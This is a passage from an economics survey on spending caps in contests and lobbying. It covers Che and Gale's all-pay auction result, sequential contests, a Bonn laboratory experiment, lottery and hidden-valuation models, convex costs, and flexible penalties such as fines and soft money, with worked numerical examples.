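Total contributions are also a poor measure of how much money influences policy. Pastine and Pastine instead measure how often lobbying changes the politician's decision. A tighter cap always reduces influence by that measure, even when introducing the cap raises total contributions. Voters worried about bought decisions might therefore support a cap that those worried about expensive campaigns would oppose.

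### Prizes contested one after another

Rivals often meet more than once, and the outcome of one contest can affect the next. In *Caps in Sequential Contests*, Megidish and Sela (2010) study two contestants who compete for two identical prizes, one after the other. Each contestant values a second prize no more than the first. For example, a company with one licence may have less use for another.

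Suppose company A values its first licence at 100 and a second at 40, while company B values them at 60 and 20. If A loses the first round, it still values a licence at 100 in the second, while B values another at only 20, so A can expect to gain 80. If A wins the first round, it gets 100 but can expect nothing from the second. Winning the first round is therefore worth only 20 more to A than losing it. The same calculation for B gives 40, so B has a stronger incentive to win the first round even though A values each licence more.

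Without caps, B wins the first round 75% of the time and total effort over both rounds averages 32.3. A first-round cap just below 10 (half of the lower stake) makes both companies spend the limit, and each wins half the time. The total rises to nearly 42.7. More than half of the increase comes in the second round, which has no cap. A now wins the first licence more often, and when it does, the companies value the remaining licence at 40 and 60 instead of 100 and 20, a closer match that makes both spend more.

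Megidish and Sela prove that a first-round cap set at half the lower stake never reduces the overall total, and raises it whenever the two stakes differ. A second-round cap has a less predictable effect because it also changes what the companies stand to gain in the first round. In this example, adding a second-round cap just below 10 and raising the first-round cap to just below 20 would bring the total to nearly 60.

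With other valuations, a second-round cap can reduce spending. Suppose A values the two licences at 100 and 60, and B at 50 and 40. Without caps, winning the first round is worth 50 to each company, so they compete hard, and spending across both rounds totals 86.9. A cap of 20 in the second round changes the value of winning the first to 80 for A and 45 for B. This makes the first round less even, and total spending falls to 75.2. The saving comes entirely from the first round, where spending falls from 50 to 35.2. A regulator who looked only at the second round would see spending rise from an average of 36.9 to 40.

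### Limits on research and the speed of innovation

Che and Gale remark that limiting each firm's research spending could raise total research and shorten the expected time to innovation. They don't model the timing, and whether they are right depends on how research produces a discovery.

If each laboratory has its own chance of success and that chance rises in proportion to its effort, a cap of 20 speeds up the discovery in the 100/50 example. Total effort rises from an average of 37.5 to a steady 40. Steady effort also helps because, without a cap, both laboratories sometimes put in very little, and the discovery then takes a long time.

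But the discovery may depend on how much the best-funded laboratory can do alone. Without a cap, the higher of the two efforts averages about 29. A cap of 20 reduces it to 20, so the discovery would probably come later even though the laboratories spend more in total. If a third laboratory joins at a cap of 15, total effort rises to 45 but the highest effort falls to 15.

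## Testing the cap prediction in the laboratory

Few people could work out the equilibrium of an all-pay auction in their heads, so a cap might not affect real contestants the way Che and Gale's model implies. Che and Gale warned against generalising their result without testing it against data. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) report what they describe as the first experiment on how caps and tie-breaking rules affect unequal rivals. A strict cap made the weaker contestants bid more, as the theory predicts, but it didn't raise total spending, because the stronger contestants bid less and some of the weaker ones still gave up.

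### Five versions of one contest

The experiment took place at the University of Bonn with 240 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each round, two people bid for a prize worth 180 Talers (the experiment's currency) to one of them and 60 to the other. Each knew both valuations, and both paid their bids. Everyone played 40 rounds, 20 as the stronger contestant and 20 as the weaker, against a randomly chosen opponent each time.

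Each participant played under only one of five sets of rules. The first had a cap of 200, which amounts to no cap because nobody would pay more than 180 for the prize. The second had a strict cap of 29, just under half the weaker contestant's valuation. In Che and Gale's model, a cap at about this level raises total spending the most, from 40 to 58. The third had a milder cap of 53, which should leave total spending at 40.

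The last two versions kept the cap of 53 but favoured the weaker contestant in ties, to test Szech's theory that such a rule can raise spending further. Under her formulas, total spending for these valuations is highest, at 90, when the cap is 45 and the weaker contestant wins three quarters of ties. One version came close to this by letting the weaker contestant win five sixths of ties, a chance familiar from rolling dice. In the other, simpler version, the weaker contestant won every tie.

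The table compares the equilibrium predictions with average bids in the last ten rounds of each role, when participants had had time to learn.

| Cap, and who wins ties | Stronger, predicted | Stronger, observed | Weaker, predicted | Weaker, observed | Total, predicted | Total, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap, coin toss | 30.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| 29, coin toss | 29.0 | 25.2 | 29.0 | 20.2 | 58.0 | 45.4 |
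| 53, coin toss | 30.0 | 35.2 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| 53, weaker wins five sixths | 33.3 | 25.7 | 47.0 | 26.1 | 80.3 | 51.9 |
| 53, weaker wins all | 23.4 | 27.0 | 45.2 | 31.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

### The strict cap

The cap of 29 clearly encouraged the weaker contestants, whose average bid rose from 12.4 to 20.2. If the cap had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the stronger contestants' average bid fell from 33.3 to 25.2, when it was predicted to fall by only 1. As a result, the total barely changed.

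The model had predicted a rise of 18. Nearly a third of the shortfall comes from the contest without a cap, where people spent 5.7 more than predicted in equilibrium. Such overbidding is common in all-pay auction experiments. The rest comes from participants under the cap, who didn't always bid the full 29. Over all 40 rounds, stronger contestants bid 29 about 84% of the time, while weaker ones did so 68% of the time and bid nothing 22% of the time. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues point out that mistakes under the cap could only lower total spending, since nobody could bid more than the equilibrium amount.

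The cap of 29 also made the prediction hard to satisfy. If both contestants bid the cap, the weaker one has an even chance of a prize worth 60, so it gains only 1 Taler on average, less than two cents, and loses 29 half the time. With a cap of 25, the predicted total would have been 50, still well above 40, and the weaker contestant would have gained 5 on average. The experiment therefore tested Che and Gale's result where the predicted rise in spending was almost at its largest but the weaker contestant had very little reason to compete. With a somewhat lower cap, spending might have come closer to the predicted total.

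The cap did not raise spending, but it left the contestants worse off as a group. Their combined average payoff fell from 107.7 Talers to 92.0. Judging from the payoffs, the weaker contestant, who valued the prize less, won about 35% of the time under the cap, compared with 22% without it.

### The milder caps

Total spending was higher under all three versions of the milder cap than without a cap, but only one of the increases is statistically significant. When the weaker contestant won every tie, total spending rose from 45.7 to 58.2, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that none of the increases under the milder cap is significant, but the tests in their appendix show that this one is.

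The other two increases, of about 6 and 7 Talers, could easily be due to chance. Participants in the same group met repeatedly and learned from one another's bids, so the analysis counts each group of eight as one observation. That leaves only six observations for each set of rules, and an experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect.

Favourable ties encouraged the weaker contestants, though far less than predicted. Under the cap of 53, giving them five sixths of ties instead of half raised their average bid from 17.5 to 26.1, compared with a predicted rise from 10 to 47. The stronger contestants cut their average bid from 35.2 to 25.7, although they were predicted to bid slightly more in response to the tougher competition, and the total hardly changed.

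Llorente-Saguer and colleagues described the effect on revenue (total bids) differently as their paper developed. In a first draft (2016), they wrote that caps "can also improve revenue". In 2020, they wrote that a strict cap does not increase revenue but a mild one can, even where theory predicts no change. In the more cautious published version, they called the overall effect muted. Over all 40 rounds, total bids under the milder cap with a coin toss were 12.2 higher than without a cap, but the gap was only 7.1 in the later rounds used for the published tests. Some of the apparent effect may therefore have come from inexperienced bidding.

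### Why stronger contestants sometimes gave up

Stronger contestants often bid nothing, which was the strangest behaviour in the experiment. Under the cap of 29, a stronger contestant would have earned an average of 91.8 by bidding the cap against their opponents' actual bids, compared with 19.3 by bidding zero.

Risk aversion may explain some of the low bids. Participants who described themselves as unwilling to take risks tended to avoid bidding 29. But risk aversion can't explain why both sides often bid zero under the same rules, because when a rival often bids zero, even a contestant who hates losing money would do better with a tiny bid.

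Llorente-Saguer and colleagues think a better explanation is level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing a bid at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

The cap of 53 with ties favouring the weaker contestant shows how this can lead both sides to bid nothing:

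1. Level-0 players bid at random between 0 and 53.
2. Level-1 players bid 53, which beats almost any random bid.
3. Level-2 players expect their opponent to bid 53. The stronger contestant would win only a sixth of ties, a chance worth 30, so it stays out. The weaker would win five sixths, which is worth 50 to it, but that is still less than the 53 it would have to pay. It stays out too.

If a coin toss settled ties instead, a tie would be worth 90 to the stronger contestant, and a level-2 player in that role would bid 53. Level-k reasoning can therefore explain why unfavourable ties drove stronger contestants away.

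The level-k explanation works less well for the strict cap. If level-0 players bid at random, everyone at a higher level should bid 29, yet weaker contestants bid nothing in more than a fifth of rounds. Assuming level-0 players bid zero would account for the zero bids, but players at the next few levels should then bid only slightly more than zero. Most people bid 29. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues consider three assumptions about level-0 players, and a model with that much freedom can fit many patterns after the fact, so the case for level-k is suggestive at best.

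Level-k also leaves out learning. Participants' bids tended to resemble their own previous bids, and stronger contestants often reacted to their last opponent's bid, even though they would face someone else next. For example, when the weaker contestant won every tie, a stronger contestant who had just met a high bid tended to bid less in the next round. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues acknowledge that none of the models they discuss can explain these reactions.

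### Earlier experiments with equal spending limits

Amnon Rapoport and Wilfred Amaldoss published an experiment in 2000 in which two equal rivals faced the same spending limit. Participants chose from a short list of amounts, and neither won the prize if they tied. A 2002 experiment by Amaldoss and Sanjay Jain used similar rules for a patent race between firms that valued the patent differently. In both experiments, average behaviour was close to the equilibrium the researchers had calculated.

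But *Caps on Bidding in All-Pay Auctions* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy, 2006) corrected the analysis of the first experiment by identifying equilibria that Rapoport and Amaldoss had missed. The same three researchers had already written a similar correction to the patent-race study, *A Comment on "David vs. Goliath"* (2003).

Suppose two contestants value a prize at 10, can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3, and both lose if they tie. In one equilibrium, each bids 3 with probability 70% and each of the other amounts with probability 10%, and their combined spending averages 4.8. In another equilibrium, one contestant bids 0 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%, while the other bids 3 with probability 80% and 1 with probability 20%. Their combined spending then averages 3. The contestants are equally strong and face the same limit in both cases, so the rules alone don't determine how much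 they will spend. An experimenter who knew of only the first equilibrium might see an average of 3 and wrongly conclude that people weren't playing an equilibrium.

Rapoport and Amaldoss re-examined their data and concluded in 2008 that it did not support the unequal equilibria. Their original reading may therefore have been right, but the correction shows that it needed more evidence than they first gave. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues reduced the problem by letting participants bid in tenths of a Taler, which brings the contest closer to the continuous model, where the equilibrium is unique for their valuations. They note that they can't completely rule out additional equilibria.

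*Contests with Incumbency Advantages* (Otsubo, 2012) studied a limit as a way of changing how much people spend, which neither of the earlier experiments was designed to do. In the experiment, 256 students in Jena played 60 rounds each. An incumbent and a challenger valued winning equally, but the incumbent won ties. The spending limit was either 8 or 13, and the prize was worth either 15 or 20.

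In Otsubo's model, the two candidates' average spending adds up to the limit, so lowering the limit from 13 to 8 should reduce average total spending by the same amount. It should also hurt the challenger, who has to outspend the incumbent to win. With a prize of 15, the challenger's chance of winning should fall from 40% to about 16%.

*Do campaign spending limits diminish competition?* (Otsubo, 2013) reports that the students' behaviour confirmed the predictions that a tighter limit would reduce spending and entrench the incumbent. The lower spending is not very surprising, since a lower limit rules out the highest bids. The change in who won is better evidence for the theory, because the same limit applied to both candidates. It also supports Szech's point that the effect of a cap depends on who wins ties.

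### From students to companies

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses what the prize is worth to each person and changes one rule at a time. The experimenter can therefore tell whether the cap changed behaviour, which is hard to do in an election or an industry where nobody can observe how much the contestants value the prize.

The stakes in Bonn were small, however. The prize was worth €3 to the stronger contestant and €1 to the weaker, and only four of the 40 rounds counted towards anyone's pay, so a mistake in a typical round cost a few cents on average. A company with billions at stake would probably think harder about its rivals' plans. If that brought its behaviour closer to equilibrium, a cap could raise spending by more than it did in Bonn.

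The students knew how much both contestants valued the prize and kept changing opponents, whereas real contestants may be unsure of their rivals' valuations and may face the same rivals for years. The computer also refused any bid above the cap, so these experiments did not test how contestants would respond if they could get round a limit, for example by spending through another organisation.

A regulator could choose a cap that reduces spending without assuming equilibrium behaviour or knowing either contestant's valuation, provided that current spending is measurable, the cap holds, and no new contestant joins. Two contestants who obey a cap can't spend more than twice its level between them, so a cap below half their current total is certain to reduce spending. In the Bonn experiment, any cap below about 22.8 would have done so, regardless of how well the participants reasoned.

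## Setting a cap when strength is hidden or luck matters

In Che and Gale's model, each contestant knows exactly what the prize is worth to its rival, and the higher effort always wins. The underdog often stays out, and a cap can bring it back in. If luck also affects who wins, the underdog competes even without a cap, and a contestant who can only guess at its rival's valuation may not know it is the underdog. In both cases, a cap usually lowers total effort, although there are exceptions.

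### A cap in a lottery contest

In the lottery contest with valuations of 100 and 50, the contestants put in 22.2 and 11.1 without a cap. A cap of 20 therefore restrains only the stronger one, and the total depends on how the weaker one responds.

If the stronger contestant puts in m and the weaker puts in y, the weaker wins with probability y/(m + y). One more unit of effort raises that probability by about m/(m + y)², and the prize is worth 50 to the weaker contestant. It adds effort until the extra gain equals the extra cost of 1, which happens when (m + y)² = 50m. Its best response is therefore

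y = √(50m) − m

and the total is √(50m), which falls whenever m falls. With a cap of 20, the weaker contestant puts in 11.6 and the total is 31.6, down from 33.3.

The weaker contestant hardly reacts because it was already competing all the time. As the cap tightens from 22.2 to 12.5, the weaker contestant's effort rises by only 1.4, while the stronger contestant's falls by 9.7. Below 12.5 the cap binds both, so total effort is twice the cap.

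| Cap | Total in the all-pay auction | Total in the lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 30 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 31.6 |
| 15 | 30 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

A regulator who doesn't know which model fits could choose a cap of 15, which lowers total spending in both models. A cap of 20 is a good choice only if luck plays a large part.

Lower spending doesn't necessarily help the contestants. For any cap between 12.5 and 22.2, their combined gain stays at 50, because the prize goes more often to the contestant who values it less, and the value lost this way cancels the saving in spending. If the stronger contestant valued the prize at more than twice what the weaker did, a cap in the corresponding range would leave the contestants worse off as a group.

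Fang solved the lottery contest for any number of unequal lobbyists and showed that Che and Gale's perverse effect does not arise in it. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found in 1993 that a politician running an all-pay auction can collect more by barring the lobbyist who values the prize most, but this does not happen in a lottery contest either. Suppose three lobbyists value a contract at 100, 50 and 50. Barring the first would raise total spending from at most 37.5 to 50 in an all-pay auction, but cut it from 40 to 25 in a lottery contest.

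Even when luck matters less than in the lottery contest, it can keep a cap from raising total spending. If each effort is raised to the power 1.3 before the chances of winning are calculated, the usual two contestants spend 40.1 without a cap, which is more than in the all-pay auction. A cap of 20 lowers the total to 35.9. But at some higher power, the same cap starts to raise the total.

In *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023) studied contests with several players in which a higher bid does not guarantee a win. They found that a designer who wants the most total effort should impose no cap. The cases in their appendix raise bids to a power of at most 1, so they don't show what happens when luck plays only a small part.

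Fu and colleagues also explain why making rivals more equal achieves less when two of them are strong. The strong contestants already have to beat each other, and the weaker one still faces both of them under a cap. For example, in a lottery contest where three contestants value the prize at 100, 100 and 50, the weakest puts in nothing and the other two put in 25 each. A cap of 20 cuts the strong contestants' combined effort by 10 and draws only 4.7 from the weakest.

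### When contestants know only their own valuation

Now suppose that the higher effort always wins, but each of two contestants knows only its own valuation. Each valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The contestants no longer need to randomise, because their hidden valuations already make their efforts hard to predict.

Without a cap, a contestant with valuation v exerts effort v²/2. Someone who exerts the effort of a contestant with valuation z wins with probability z, so imitating a slightly higher valuation raises the expected prize at the rate v. Effort must rise with valuation at the same rate to cancel this gain, and adding up the increases from zero gives v²/2. Average effort per contestant is one sixth, or about 0.167.

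With a cap m, everyone whose valuation is above some threshold t puts in exactly m. A contestant at the threshold must do equally well in two ways:

- If it puts in t²/2 as before, it wins with probability t and gains t²/2 on average.
- If it puts in m, it beats everyone below the threshold and half of those above it. Its chance is (1 + t)/2, and it gains t(1 + t)/2 − m.

The two are equal when m = t/2. A cap of 0.25 therefore gives a threshold of 0.5. A contestant just below the threshold puts in about 0.125, one just above it puts in 0.25, and nobody chooses an effort in between.

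With the cap, contestants with valuations between 0.5 and about 0.71 put in more effort, and those above 0.71 put in less. The increases add 0.014 to average effort, but the reductions take away 0.035, so the average falls from 0.167 to 0.146. A tighter cap always lowers the average further.

Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, prove that a cap lowers expected total effort for any number of contestants whose valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution, uniform or not. In the example, a third contestant would raise the uncapped total from 0.333 to 0.5, and a cap of 0.25 would then reduce the total by 19%, compared with 12.5% with two contestants.

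The sudden jump in the full-information contest occurred because the underdog started competing. When valuations are hidden, the threshold moves gradually with the cap, and no contestant is known to be the underdog. Olszewski and Siegel suggest that hidden valuations have much the same effect as having many contestants, because everyone faces the same competition.

This reassurance may not hold when there is only a little uncertainty about valuations. Suppose everyone knows that one company values a contract at between 95 and 105 and its rival values it at between 45 and 55. Under a cap of 20, even a rival with a valuation of 45 gains by tying, so both companies spend 20 and the total is 40. Without a cap, the total would be close to the 37.5 of the full-information contest.

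### When extra effort costs more and more

The results so far assume that every unit of effort costs the same. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, let the cost vary in contests with hidden valuations. They found that if each extra unit costs no more than the last, a cap cannot raise average effort, however many contestants there are. If each extra unit costs more than the last (a convex cost), a suitable cap raises average effort once there are enough contestants.

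Contestants care about what their effort costs them, and a cap reduces that cost on average. When costs are convex, the highest efforts also cost the most per unit. A cap removes some of those efforts and encourages other contestants to make moderate ones, so total effort can rise while total cost falls.

This can happen even with two contestants if the cost of effort rises steeply enough. Suppose that in the previous example effort costs 1 per unit up to 0.25 and 100 per unit after that. Without a cap, contestants with high valuations choose efforts only slightly above 0.25, and average effort is 0.132. A cap of 0.25 lowers their efforts only slightly, but it leads contestants with valuations between 0.5 and 0.71 to raise theirs to the cap, so average effort rises to 0.146.

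In Olszewski and Siegel's example, half of a very large number of contestants win identical prizes. Valuations are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the version with rising costs, effort costs 1 per unit up to 0.25 and 4 per unit above that.

| Cost of effort | Cap | Average effort | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Rising | None | 0.156 | 0.25 |
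| Rising | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In this example, the cap makes many contestants better off and none worse off. Those with high valuations avoid their most burdensome effort, and some with lower valuations get a chance at a prize they would not have competed for without the cap.

The range of harmful caps can also be wide. In another of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, a quarter of the contestants win a prize and the cost is the square of effort. Without a cap, the winners put in an effort of 0.87, and any cap between 0.29 and 0.87 raises total effort. At a cap of 0.5, average effort is 15% higher than without one, but the average cost is a third lower.

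Scarce prizes make this outcome more likely. When many people compete for a few prizes, their total cost of effort nearly equals the value of the prizes, with or without a cap. The cap spreads that cost over more contestants, who each exert less effort. Because each unit of effort costs less at lower levels, total effort rises.

*Bid caps in large contests* reports that rigid caps always lower total costs in large contests, whatever the shape of the cost function. A regulator whose aim is to reduce effort, however, needs to know how quickly the cost of effort rises.

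### Unequal and linked information

Gavious and colleagues assume that all the contestants' valuations come from the same distribution. Sahuguet's *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* (2006) drops that assumption. Its two contestants have valuations drawn uniformly from ranges that start at 0, but one range has a higher maximum. Sahuguet proves that some binding cap always raises expected total effort, even though each unit of effort costs as much as the last.

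This increase is tiny. If the maximums are 1 and 0.5, Sahuguet's formulas imply that the best cap raises the total by less than 0.001%. Even if they are 1 and 0.1, the increase is only about 0.15%. But if the contestants knew that their valuations were 100 and 10, a cap could raise the total by as much as 82%. Sahuguet's result shows that Che and Gale's effect can still occur when valuations are hidden, but a regulator has little reason to worry about it when the ranges are this wide.

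The effect can be larger when one contestant knows more about the prize than the other. Suppose two companies want a mining licence that is worth the same to both, either 10 or 100 with equal probability, and only one company knows which. Without a cap, they spend a total of 32.5 on average. Under a cap of 24, there is an equilibrium in which the uninformed company always spends 24, while the informed company spends 24 when the licence is worth 100 and nothing when it is worth 10. The average total is then 36. The uninformed company is willing to spend more because the cap prevents a rival that knows the licence is worth 100 from outspending it.

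Chen (2019), in *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions*, considers contestants whose private estimates of the prize tend to move together, and finds that a cap has opposing effects. It weakens competition among contestants with high estimates. But it also softens the winner's curse, the bad news that a winner's rivals probably thought less of the prize. A contestant who bids the cap can win a tie against an equally optimistic rival, so winning is a weaker sign that rivals had lower estimates, and contestants are willing to bid more.

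The third effect in Chen's model arises because contestants use their own estimates to infer their rivals' estimates. This inference reduces competition when the cap is relatively low and increases it when the cap is relatively high. It may therefore be as important to find out whether estimates are linked as how large they are.

### When the regulator knows less than the contestants

Lobbyists may know a good deal about one another while the legislators who set the cap know very little about them. Matějka and colleagues also consider this case, with two rivals who know both valuations and a government that knows only that each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Che and Gale's formulas still apply to the rivals because they know both valuations.

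Suppose the government sets a cap of 0.25. Working through the possible pairs of valuations gives three outcomes:

- In 75% of cases, at least one valuation is below 0.5, and the cap leaves expected spending unchanged.
- In about 18% of cases, the cap lowers spending, by as much as half.
- In about 7% of cases, it raises spending, by at most a third.

Averaged over all the cases, total spending falls from 0.278 to 0.251. Matějka and colleagues prove that in this setting, tightening a binding cap always lowers expected total spending. They conclude that legislators need not worry much about Che and Gale's effect, because a law applies to many contests over many years and nobody can predict the valuations in each.

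A cap can still raise total spending in a particular contest, including when the rivals don't know each other's valuations. With a cap of 0.25, rivals who value the prize at 0.6 and 0.3 would spend a total of 0.295 instead of 0.225, because the first would raise their spending to the cap. That result alone would not show that the law had failed.

The argument is weaker for a rule aimed at one contest between a clear leader and a clear follower. The regulator and the rivals then know something about who is stronger, so the case is closer to Che and Gale's. Matějka and colleagues also warn that real interest groups are often poorly organised and may not behave as the equilibrium predicts.

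They also argue that the best cap is zero if the effort produces nothing useful. When both valuations are hidden, an uncapped contest gives the prize to the contestant who values it more, and it is worth 0.667 to the winner on average. But the contestants spend 0.333, leaving a net gain of 0.333. With a cap of zero, a coin toss decides the winner, which yields an average gain of 0.5 without any spending.

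For hidden valuations, the proof requires a condition on how valuations are distributed. The condition rules out, for example, a distribution in which many contestants care little about the prize and a rare one values it enormously. With such a distribution, finding the rare contestant might justify the spending in a contest.

The table lists the conditions under which a rigid cap can raise total effort. Unless otherwise noted, each unit of effort costs the same and both contestants face the same cap.

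| Contest | Can a rigid cap raise total effort? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction with known, unequal valuations and ties settled by a coin toss | Yes. With valuations of 100 and 50, caps between 18.75 and 25 do so | Che and Gale |
| The same, but the judge mildly favours the weaker contestant | Introducing a cap can raise it, but tightening a binding cap lowers it | Pastine and Pastine |
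| Two all-pay auctions, one after the other | Yes, partly by making the next contest more even | Megidish and Sela |
| All-pay auction with a different cap for each contestant | Yes, significantly | Hart |
| Lottery contest | No | Fang |
| Hidden valuations from the same distribution | Not on average, but it can in a particular case | Matějka and colleagues |
| The same, but each extra unit of effort costs more | Yes, with enough contestants or a steep enough rise in cost | Gavious and colleagues |
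| Hidden valuations from different uniform ranges starting at zero | Yes, but by very little | Sahuguet |
| Many contestants and many prizes | Only if each extra unit of effort costs more | Olszewski and Siegel |
| Rivals know both valuations, but the regulator knows only that both come from the same uniform range | Not on average, but it can in a particular case | Matějka and colleagues |

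## Using penalties and taxes instead of a firm cap

Contestants can exceed many official limits by paying a fine or tax. After Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, his party was fined $3.2 million for breaking the spending cap and raising $1.2 million illegally, but the result stood. US baseball and basketball leagues charge teams a "luxury tax" in proportion to how far their payrolls exceed the salary cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), who give these examples in a comment on Che and Gale's paper, show that flexible caps can work quite differently from rigid ones. If effort and penalties cost every contestant the same, a flexible cap in an all-pay auction always lowers effort but does not change total outlay.

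### Why effort falls but outlay does not

In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, suppose each unit of effort costs 1 up to a limit of 20 and 3 beyond it. An effort of 30 then costs 50, of which 20 is a penalty.

This contest is easiest to solve by treating each contestant as choosing an outlay instead of an effort, as Che and Gale suggest in their reply. Both contestants face the same prices, so whoever pays more also supplies more effort and wins. The contest in outlays is therefore the original all-pay auction, with the same average total outlay of 37.5 and the same chances of winning.

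The penalties change only how much effort an outlay buys. An outlay of 20 or less buys as much as before, but an outlay of 50 now buys 30 units instead of 50. The stronger contestant's average effort falls from 25 to 19 and the weaker's from 12.5 to 9.5, for a total of 28.5. The remaining 9 of their combined average outlay of 37.5 goes to penalties.

If an effort of x costs c(x), the stronger contestant puts in x or less with probability c(x)/v2, and the weaker one with probability (v1 − v2 + c(x))/v1. A flexible cap raises the cost of efforts above the limit, which makes high efforts less likely for both. Kaplan and Wettstein add that a higher cost of effort also lowers effort when contestants don't know each other's valuations, a result from earlier work by Kaplan and others.

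A rigid cap of 20 would have raised total effort to 40. Under the flexible cap, the stronger contestant can still outspend its rival by paying a penalty, so the weaker one has no more reason to compete than before.

| Rule | Total effort | Total outlay | Stronger contestant's chance of winning | Contestants' combined gain | Penalties paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
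| Rigid cap of 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 35 | 0 |
| Effort above 20 costs three times as much | 28.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 9 |

The contestants should be indifferent to the flexible cap. The people who receive the effort, such as a politician who collects contributions, are worse off under it. Kaplan and Wettstein argue that the effect on everyone else depends on what happens to the penalties. Fines can pay for something useful, so in the example other people could gain up to 9. If the penalty is a ban from future competitions, the contestants lose just as much but nobody receives anything.

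### Very steep penalties and fixed fines

Olszewski and Siegel find the contrast with rigid caps puzzling, because a steep enough penalty is nearly a rigid cap. If each unit above 20 cost 1,000, Kaplan and Wettstein's formulas would give a total effort of 24, but a rigid cap at 20 gives 40.

This happens because the stronger contestant can still put in 20.03 despite the penalty, pay 50 in all and be certain to win, provided the judge notices the extra 0.03. If the judge treated 20 and 20.03 as a tie, the penalty would in effect become a rigid cap, and total effort would be about 40. An extremely steep penalty may therefore raise effort in practice, although the model implies that it lowers effort.

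A fixed fine for any violation, however small, can also act like a rigid cap. If both contestants put in the limit of 20 and tie, the stronger one gains 30 on average. It could win for certain by going slightly over the limit, but it would then gain 80 minus the fine, which is worthwhile only if the fine is less than 50. With a larger fine, both contestants stay at 20, total effort is 40, and nobody pays the fine. A regulator who wants effort to fall should therefore let the penalty start near zero and grow with the excess.

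Actual penalties can be hard to classify as gradual or fixed. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, cite a US law that sets the minimum fine for an illegal contribution at 300% of the amount involved and the maximum at $50,000 or 1,000% of that amount, whichever is greater. A donor who gave $100 too much could owe anything from $300 to $50,000. The minimum resembles a gradual penalty because it grows with the excess contribution, while the $50,000 maximum resembles a fixed fine. From 2003 to 2008, the Federal Election Commission imposed penalties in 600 cases, totaling $18.6 million, or an average of about $31,000 per case.

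### Contestants with different costs

Kaplan and Wettstein assume that effort costs both contestants the same. In their reply, Che and Gale let the costs differ and show that a flexible cap can then raise total outlay, much as a rigid one can.

Che and Gale's argument rests on what they call an equalizing shift. A rule produces one if, for any amount the weaker contestant might spend, it raises what the stronger contestant would have to spend to match the effort that amount buys. The stronger contestant's advantage then shrinks, and they prove that total expected outlay rises.

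When both contestants value the prize equally, total outlay equals what the stronger contestant would have to pay to match the highest effort the weaker one could afford. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both, and each unit of effort costs the stronger contestant 1 and the weaker one 2. The weaker contestant can afford at most 50 units, which would cost the stronger one 50. Total outlay is therefore 50, and total effort is 37.5.

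Now add a limit of 20. Its effect depends on what kind of penalty follows:

- **A fine in money.** Suppose two lobbyists must pay 2 for every unit above the limit, and must raise the fine in the same way as their contributions. The weaker lobbyist finds raising money twice as hard, so the fine is also twice as burdensome for it. It can now afford 30 units, which would cost the stronger lobbyist 50, and total outlay doesn't change.
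- **A penalty that hurts both equally.** Suppose instead that each unit above the limit brings a risk of prison that both lobbyists would pay 2 to avoid. The weaker lobbyist can afford 35 units, which would cost the stronger one 65, so total outlay rises from 50 to 65. The weaker lobbyist wins 35.5% of the time instead of 25%.

In the prison example, total effort still falls, from 37.5 to 34.9, so a rule that equalizes the rivals doesn't always make them try harder. Che and Gale's result is about outlay rather than effort.

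But effort can rise too if the cap affects only the stronger contestant. Che and Gale consider lobbyists who can substitute personal effort for money. Suppose a company raises money at a cost of 1 per unit, while a citizens' group relies on volunteers, whose time costs 2 per unit. A limit of 20 on money doesn't affect the group, but the company must use staff time beyond that, also at 2 per unit. Matching the group's highest effort of 50 would cost the company 80 instead of 50. Total outlay therefore rises from 50 to 80 and total effort from 37.5 to 48, and the group wins 46% of the time.

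Olszewski and Siegel find that when there are very many contestants and prizes, a flexible cap always lowers total effort, even if costs and penalties vary from person to person, because it hardly changes who wins. In a small contest, a regulator should check whether the penalty burdens the underdog as much as the leader. A fine that a rich company barely notices and a poor rival can't pay would widen the gap between them, but the threat of prison might narrow it.

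### A judge with a favourite and a costly way round

Kaplan and Wettstein's result also depends on the judge being impartial. In *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform*, Pastine and Pastine (2013) again consider the politician who prefers one lobbyist's policy, but under a law that limits direct contributions and not "soft money", which in their model goes to outside groups that support the politician. The politician doesn't control how these groups spend the money, so a dollar of it is worth less than a dollar contributed directly.

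Suppose the lobbyists value the decision at 100 and 50, the politician's preference for the weaker lobbyist's policy is worth 10, and a dollar of soft money is worth a third as much as a dollar contributed directly. The table applies Pastine and Pastine's formulas. Effort here means the value of all contributions to the politician.

| Limit on direct contributions | Total effort | Total outlay | Chance that the stronger lobbyist wins |
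|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 47.5 | 75% |
| 50 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 57% |
| 20 | 41.5 | 64.5 | 69% |
| Complete ban | 22.5 | 67.5 | 75% |

With an impartial politician, outlay would be 37.5 in every row. Here it rises each time the limit gets tighter.

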